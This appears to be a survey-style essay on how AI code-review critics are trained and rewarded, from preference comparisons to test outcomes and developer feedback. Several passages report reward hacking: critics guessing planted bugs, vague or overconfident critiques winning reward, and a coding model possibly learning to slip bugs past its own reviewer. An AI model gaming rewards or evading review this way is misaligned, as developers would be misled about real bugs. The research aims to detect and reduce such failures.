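Planting bugs had a drawback. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, without the search, had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and people had caught.

When raters know about one bug, they will usually prefer a critique that names it, and comments about other faults will seldom change their choice. Those comments also make the critique longer, and raters may take them for nitpicks. A critic can therefore do well in training by guessing which bug a contractor would plant and saying little else.

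A contractor plants a bug by changing a few lines of an existing answer. ChatGPT can make mistakes that are hard to imitate this way, such as misunderstanding the request and writing tidy code for a different task. McAleese and colleagues don't list the omitted types of error, so it is a guess that these mistakes were among them. The code in their tests was also short, and they didn't study bugs spread over many lines or files.

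Longer critiques from the search recovered some of the loss and generally improved results on both kinds of bug. The researchers also suggest training a model to plant the bugs, which could make them more like models' real mistakes.

Reviewers who know the bug give much more reliable preferences, but only about the kinds of bugs someone thought to plant. For everything else, developers depend on what a reward model learns from ordinary comparisons.

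### Length and style in reward models

Reward models trained on ordinary preference comparisons learn to associate length strongly with reward, even though the data favors longer answers only mildly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer won 56–63% of the comparisons in public preference datasets.

Choosing critiques by score is part of the reason a slight preference for length can become a strong one. If longer critiques win 60% of the time and a reward model can detect only length, it should score the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Anyone who then picks the higher-scoring critique gets the longer one every time.

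Wang and colleagues measured how far style can outweigh correctness, using a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers on subjects including code and mathematics, each written in short, detailed and formatted versions. Their reward model chose the right answer 87.6% of the time when it was also longer or more formatted, and 70.6% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer was longer or more formatted, accuracy fell to 42.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

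In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they compared reward models with real human choices. They selected pairs of chat answers in which people had preferred the shorter, plainer one. Five reward models agreed with the people on between 20% and 51% of these pairs. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often reward models are wrong in general. But a terse, correct bug report and a long list of suggestions make just this kind of pair.

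Some of what looks like bias in reward models is human taste. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared people's choices with those of reward models. The reward models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked them too, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases.

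The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vague answers and answers full of jargon. Across the five features the researchers studied, the models tended to score answers with more of the feature higher (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly favored answers with less of it (−0.12). The human figures come from only 100 pairs per feature.

Vagueness may be the most worrying of these for a critic. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. "Boundary conditions may need more attention" is safe to write about `page_count` or nearly any other function. Critique A makes two definite claims, and a rater who tries an empty list will find that the second is false.

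Reward models also tend to score answers lower when they express doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five gave the higher score to the one stated without hesitation. A critic trained on such a reward would learn to report a possible bug as a certain one, although a developer deciding whether to spend an hour on it would want to know the difference.

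These studies tested general-purpose reward models on chat, factual questions and set problems. A reward model for code critiques should do better if it is trained on ratings from people who were shown a known bug in the code. If the raters had no such help, the model can go wrong in the same ways, and critiques are harder to check than many chat answers.

### Correcting the reward

Remedies for bias in reward models go back several years. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees (2025)* lists datasets balanced for length, penalties for long answers, and groups of reward models that vote. Voting has limited benefit because the models often make the same errors.

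Newer methods change the training data or the reward model itself. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected performance on their benchmark, reweighted the pairs and retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style favoured the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it favoured the right one. Overall accuracy barely changed. When the two answers had matching styles, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%, so the new model relied less on style but was no better at recognising a correct answer.

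In the `page_count` example, this kind of correction moves the raters who can't check the bug from 30% towards 50%. This helps because it stops training from favouring B. But it doesn't raise v, so the reward for finding the bug stays small when few raters can verify it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version of an answer was marked as worse. Their reward models still disagreed with people on 32.5% of judgments, down from 39.4%.

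Liu and colleagues edit a reward model without retraining it. In its last step, a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a list of weights and adds up the results to get a score. They find the pattern in those numbers that correlates with length, confidence or another feature, and adjust the weights so that the score depends less on it. Combining several such edits raised agreement on their difficult pairs by 18 percentage points on average.

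Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can go too far. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers in two versions, a normal one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, would sometimes choose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. A critic trained with such a reward model would be penalised for reporting bugs that take a paragraph to explain.

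Fein and colleagues reduced the errors about length and doubt by removing a single pattern from the model's internal numbers. The same approach failed for flattery. When a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models that could otherwise identify the right one favored the user's answer in about 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the pattern also made them less likely to favor a user's answer when it was right. A programmer who submits code with the note "this now handles the last page correctly" is making the same kind of suggestion.

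### When one bias replaces another

Suppressing one feature can also push a model towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = reward score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Raising the length penalty λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the penalty a success.

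A model under pressure to be brief probably drops hedges like "I'm not certain" because they take up space, and the reward model scores answers higher without them anyway. A critic could likewise save words by not mentioning that it hadn't checked whether the calling code already handles an empty list.

CriticGPT's search adjusts the reward in a similar way, but it gives a bonus for more comments instead of a penalty for more tokens. Another difference is that the search only chooses among critiques the critic has already learned to write. Its side effects are also easier to see, because McAleese and colleagues had people rate the nitpicks and invented bugs in the resulting critiques.

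That is close to the check that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or just moved it, even if the true quality of every answer is known. To find out, developers have to train or select with the corrected reward, then measure what the model writes, including features they weren't trying to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported results to show that the bias is gone.

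### AI raters in place of people

Comparisons are cheaper when a language model replaces the human raters, but AI judges of code are also swayed by surface features. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover (2025)* reports that longer variable names, claims of authority and comments declaring the code correct all made AI judges more likely to accept a program. One judge correctly rejected a program, then accepted it when such a claim was added and nothing else changed.

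In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a large model choose the better of two critiques, then trained five smaller critics on those preferences without a separate reward model. Other models used the critiques to revise their answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each revision was better than the original.

On code, the share of preferred revisions (counting ties as half) rose by 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points for four of the five critics and fell by 2.6 points for the critic that had been best at code before training. On mathematics, it fell for four of the five, by up to 10.2 points. The models are old and GPT-4's verdicts aren't tests of correctness, but the pattern is what we would expect if the judge often couldn't tell which critique was right. In mathematics, a critique can sound reasonable and still lead the reader to look for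 an error that isn't there.

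## Training critics on outcomes instead of preferences

A judge who can't tell which of two critiques is right can still find out whether a critique helped by having someone use it to revise the code, then running the result. *RL4F* (2023) is an early version of this idea. It first trains a critic to imitate written critiques, then trains it on how well GPT-3 does its task after reading the critic's feedback. For code, the obvious outcome to use is whether the revised program passes its tests.

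### Rewarding a critique when the revised code passes

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL on 18,820 programming-competition problems that came with tests. Nobody rated its critiques. The reward came from a loop:

1. A generator, meaning a language model that writes code, attempts the problem.
2. The critic reads the attempt without seeing any test results, and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".
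3. The generator revises its code after reading the critique.
4. The critique earns 1 if the revised code passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

The critic writes eight critiques of each attempt, and training compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Critiques with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

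Before this stage, the critic learned to reproduce critiques written by a model that could see the test results, but without seeing those results itself. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as shares of all solutions. The generator was Qwen2.5-Coder, which was also the critic's starting model.

| Critic | Wrong code repaired | Working code broken | Correct after revision |
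|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained as a critic | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| CTRL after imitation only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

The last column is the starting rate plus repairs minus breakages. For the fully trained critic, that is 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76. This critic repaired about as much code as GPT-4o did and broke less. It also matched an untrained critic that had access to the test results. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of solutions were correct. The comparison between critics is still informative, although these models are old and their success rates are low.

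The gains were smaller or absent on other benchmarks. On MBPP+, which has easier problems, the trained critic raised the success rate by one percentage point. On LiveCodeBench, with GPT-4o writing the code, 33.4% of revisions passed with the trained critic's help, compared with 35.4% with the untrained critic's help.

Programs revised with CTRL's help also timed out more often than first attempts (16.6% compared with 10.5% on LiveCodeBench). One published critique suggests how this can happen. The task was to count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The code counted each group and added the totals, so it double-counted stretches that met both conditions. The critique mentions this overlap, but it also falsely claims that the code skips some stretches, and it recommends checking every stretch with nested loops. A program that followed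 this advice would be correct but slower. If it finished in time, the critic would get the full reward despite the false claim.

### Full reward for a vague critique

Suppose a critic reads `page_count` and writes, "This solution is incorrect. Reconsider the edge cases and start again." A strong model tries a few inputs, finds that 20 items at 10 per page gives 3 pages, and repairs the function. The tests pass, so the critique gets a reward of 1, the same as one that named the bug. But a developer couldn't tell from it where the bug is, and the critic could write the same two sentences about almost any wrong program.

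CTRL's imitation stage encouraged something similar. When an attempt failed every test, the model writing the example critiques received a hint to ask briefly for a fresh start. That is reasonable advice for a generator that can rewrite a short program in seconds. After reinforcement learning, the critic also prompted bigger rewrites. The average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.31, compared with 0.48 for the untrained critic, on a scale where 1 means identical code. Xie and colleagues interpret this as the critic being willing to recommend major changes when they are needed, but a fresh start could produce the same low score as a well-explained redesign.

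Whether training favours specific critiques depends on how strong the generator is. Suppose the critic writes ten critiques of `page_count`, five specific and five vague. A weak generator repairs the function after four of the specific critiques and one of the vague ones. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The advantage averages +0.6 for specific critiques and −0.6 for vague ones, so training favours the specific ones. A strong generator repairs the function after all ten critiques, so every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the problem.

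For a benchmark, researchers can correct for this by having the generator revise its code after a message with no content, such as "please check your work", and subtracting the success rate of those revisions. This correction doesn't help in training, because subtracting the same amount from every critique's score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

A weaker generator would help because it has to be told what is wrong, but one that is too weak can't use good advice. In a preliminary test with three sizes of untrained model, Xie and colleagues found that critiques improved the largest generator's code but, on average, made the smallest generator's code worse. The percentages behind this finding each seem to rest on only about ten solved problems.

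SWE-Review (2026) uses a similar loop to evaluate reviewers. According to Mamdouh Alenezi's *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, it scores AI reviewers by how many tasks are resolved after a cycle of generating, reviewing and revising code. Because the score measures the whole loop rather than individual comments, a review with one decisive comment and four invented bugs can do as well as a review with only the decisive comment, provided the model revising the code ignores the invented bugs.

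### Rewarding correct verdicts as well

Rewarding only the revision can also leave a critic correcting too few wrong answers or spoiling too many right ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Critique-RL* with mathematics problems, where the generator revises an answer instead of a program. When a critique earned its reward from a correct final answer, the critic seldom spoiled right answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for a corrected answer and 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. The critic corrected more answers, but its critiques kept leading the generator to change right answers to wrong ones.

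In both cases, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore trained it first on its verdicts alone, then on

reward = (1 if the revised answer is correct) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict on the original was correct)

with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that the first stage had produced. On a standard set of competition mathematics, using a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, against 71.4% for a critic trained by the CTRL method. The generator's final accuracy was 58.4% with the new critic and 53.9% with the other. It was 45.7% with no critic at all.

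Rewarding correct verdicts penalises a critic that calls working code incorrect, which is one way of inventing a bug. But the reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. A critique that calls `page_count` incorrect because it crashes on an empty list is still rewarded, even though the function's actual bug is a different one.

### Tests made from review comments

Competition problems come with tests, but most code under review has no test for the fault a reviewer should find. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, c-CRAB, creates such tests from human review comments.

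Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 comments from human reviewers. GPT-5.2 kept 595 that raised a specific, checkable issue. For 481 of these, it wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the developer's later version. A coding agent then tried to fix the original code using only the comment. It succeeded for 234, and the researchers discarded the rest. The AI tools scored 20–32% on the benchmark. Human reviewers score 100% because of this filtering, which explains part of the gap.

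The table separates the 42 tests that run the code from the 192 that inspect its text.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code | Passed, tests that inspect the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% |

Codex and Claude Code each passed 16 of the tests that run the code, though Codex wrote a quarter as many comments. Claude Code's overall lead comes entirely from the other tests. The benchmark doesn't penalise false or trivial comments, so a critic trained on it could raise its score by writing more comments.

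The tests that inspect text cover some maintainability issues, but they can require the human reviewer's own solution. In one case, new code limited the names of data columns to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem and suggested a limit of 400 or a note in the documentation. The test checked for `TextField`, so the revision failed.

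Zhang and colleagues defend this result by arguing that only the human's fix solves the underlying problem. That seems fair here, but in a sample of 50 cases they found some tests that were too closely tied to one implementation. Training on such tests would teach a critic reviewers' preferred fixes as well as the problems they notice.

One advantage of this strictness is that vague critiques should seldom pass these tests, because a strong model told only to "start again" is unlikely to guess that a reviewer wanted a `TextField`. Vague critiques may do better on the tests that run the code. Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the agent revised the code without a review, so it is unclear how many tests it would have passed unaided. They suggest using tests like these to train reviewers but haven't tried it.

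### Developers' reactions as a training signal

Companies with a working review tool can collect a training signal more easily, because their users react to its comments as they work. Atlassian trained a filter on more than 53,000 of its AI reviewer's comments, each labelled by whether the code's author later changed the line it was about. The filter is a small language model that estimates the chance of such a change, and the tool posts only comments that score above a threshold. With the filter, authors changed the line after 40–45% of comments, close to the company's figure of about 45% for human reviewers. When Atlassian extended the tool to all its internal projects, the rate fell from about 40% to 33%, then recovered after the company retrained the filter on comments from those projects.

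The filter's only input is the comment, so it can't check whether a reported bug exists. It can still remove vague comments, which Atlassian says elsewhere is its purpose. But one of the company's examples of an unhelpful comment, "Add a blank line here", is trivial yet clear and easy to act on.

Cursor chooses between versions of its code reviewer, Bugbot, by the share of reported bugs that developers fix before merging. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, the team tested each change and released it if that share rose, using a language model to judge which bugs had been fixed. The share rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78%. Bugbot now also writes its own rules based on developers' reactions and replies, and on human comments about problems it missed.

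Zhao treats the unresolved 48% at launch as false positives, but some were probably real bugs that developers chose to leave. The choice of measure also affects which tool looks best. In Zhao's comparison, GitHub's Copilot had a resolution rate of 47%, far behind Cursor's Bugbot. Cynthia and colleagues had ranked Copilot ahead of Cursor by counting closed discussion threads. The two samples differ, so the measure may not explain the whole reversal.

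A team that keeps whatever raises the acceptance rate is training its tool by hand, and one easy way to raise the rate is to withhold doubtful findings. Cursor's *Building a better Bugbot* describes running several searches for bugs, with the edits in a different order each time, and keeping only the issues that turn up in several of them. Suppose there are three independent searches, and an issue must appear in at least two. If p is the chance that one search reports it, then

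P(kept) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If a bug is kept only when at least two of three independent searches report it, an invented bug that each search has a 10% chance of reporting is kept 2.8% of the time, and an obvious bug with a 90% chance is kept 97.2% of the time. A subtle bug with a 30% chance is kept only 21.6% of the time, although at least one search would find it 65.7% of the time. The acceptance rate would improve, but it would not count the real bugs that were lost.

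Anthropic collects opinions directly by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every comment from its code reviewer, and it uses the counts to tune the tool, according to its documentation, *Code Review*. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that its own engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings could be higher, because an engineer who ignores a wrong finding doesn't add to the count. CodeRabbit argues that thumbs are too shallow a signal and that a reviewer should learn from developers' explanations. It sells a tool that does this, but the argument is sound because a thumbs-down on critique A could mean that the bug isn't real, that the claim about a crash is false, or that the developer is in a hurry.

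### Weighing missed bugs against false alarms

A reviewer that comments rarely, and only on obvious problems, can have an acceptance rate of 100%. Companies therefore need a way to count the problems their tools miss.

OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes two measures based on the suggestions that ended up in the merged code. Precision is the share of the tool's suggestions that developers incorporated. Recall is the tool's share of all incorporated suggestions, including those from people. If developers incorporated ten suggestions and four came from the tool, its recall is 40%. A tool can't raise its recall by withholding suggestions, but a bug that every reviewer missed doesn't lower its recall.

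Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI put precision first. They accept that their reviewer will miss somewhat more bugs so that developers will trust it, and they try to catch more only when that doesn't make it less reliable. They point out that even a true comment can do harm, such as one about a typo in somebody's private research notebook. Users can give the reviewer written instructions to report only the most certain and critical problems, as many as possible, or something in between.

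Trębacz and colleagues don't publish their training reward, so their post doesn't show whether it included acceptance. They report that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which bears on missed bugs and is closer to what a team wants from review than a changed line is. But they give no figure, and better coding models could have had the same effect.

Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that OpenAI's coding model, which is the same underlying model as the reviewer, is learning to get past its own checks. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the coding model, compared with 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. These rates can't show whether the model is learning to hide bugs, because the reviewer wouldn't comment on a bug it had missed.

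Anthropic puts more weight on thoroughness. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the tool as built for depth rather than speed, and reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Separate agents look for different kinds of problems, and the tool checks each possible problem against what the code does before posting it. Checking findings one by one should discard fewer subtle bugs than a vote would, but it takes more time and money. An average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15–25.

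### What a critic rewarded only for bugs would leave out

Most human review comments concern maintainability, which tests that run the code rarely measure. If `page_count` had no bug, critique B's advice about names and types would still help the next programmer, but the critic would get no reward for it from a test. The advice could even lower the reward if the longer critique distracted the generator. The critic would also get no reward for being courteous or for writing an explanation that a tired person can follow, because its critiques go to a model during training.

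This objection is serious because advice on structure can matter as much as bug reports in software that people will maintain for years. CTRL's slower programs show that tests can also miss some problems in how code runs.

There is some direct evidence that passing tests and satisfying developers are different things. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to score the work of coding agents. These models don't write critiques, but training them involves the same choice of reward. One was trained only on whether agents' code had passed tests. The researchers then checked whether it could predict how much of an agent's code would survive into the merged version. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

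Wang and colleagues conclude that success in tests is poorly aligned with what developers keep, but the same model was also bad at predicting test results. On problems where some of eight attempts had passed and others had failed, it picked a passing attempt 45.6% of the time, while a random choice would have succeeded 57.9% of the time. It may therefore have failed with developers partly because it was a poor model.

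### Scoring qualities separately

Developers don't have to choose between a reward for bugs alone and a rater's overall liking. They can score each quality by itself and combine the scores with weights that anyone can inspect:

score = w₁ × real bugs found + w₂ × useful maintainability advice + w₃ × clarity − w₄ × false claims

A team that cares more about false alarms can raise w₄ without collecting new ratings. An overall preference doesn't allow this because it doesn't record the rater's reasons.

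If a critique's score is a plain sum of points, a critic can make up for missing a serious bug worth 60 points by offering twelve naming suggestions worth 5 each. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for AI-written code, not critiques, that gives zero to code that fails any condition a maintainer would treat as a reason to block the merge. Only the remaining code gets a weighted total. A similar rule for critiques would give zero to any that missed a known serious bug.

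Users can also do the combining themselves. Anthropic's code reviewer marks each finding as important, a nitpick or a bug that predates the change. It looks for bugs by default, but a team can widen its scope, redefine what counts as important or cap the number of nitpicks per review, for example at five.

The evidence that separate scores improve training is encouraging but indirect. Xi and colleagues' two-part reward is the simplest case. When they removed the reward for verdicts and the penalty for drifting from the second stage, a smaller critic's verdict accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.7%, and the generator's final accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.3%. A computer can check both parts of this reward, but not clarity or good structure.

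Wang and colleagues come closer to what developers care about. They had OpenAI's o3 label about 150,000 pieces of agents' work for 24 features, such as too little testing, a misunderstood request or a user asking to undo the change. Only 4% of the pieces had a record of how much of the code survived. A model trained to predict both the features and survival reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for one trained on survival alone. It also picked a passing attempt out of eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the survival-only model.

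The results were mixed, though. When the outcome was whether the pull request was merged, adding the features lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58, even though the model became much better at picking passing attempts. One method of training on survival with the features did worse than random selection. Wang and colleagues used the features only as extra training material and ranked attempts by predicted success, so they didn't test a weighted total.

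Neither study trained a code critic on separate scores for bugs, maintainability and clarity. McAleese and colleagues had some of the ratings needed to do this, since CriticGPT's raters scored several qualities separately. Researchers could test whether separate scores help by training one critic on a weighted total of those scores and another on the overall rankings, then comparing the two on new code.
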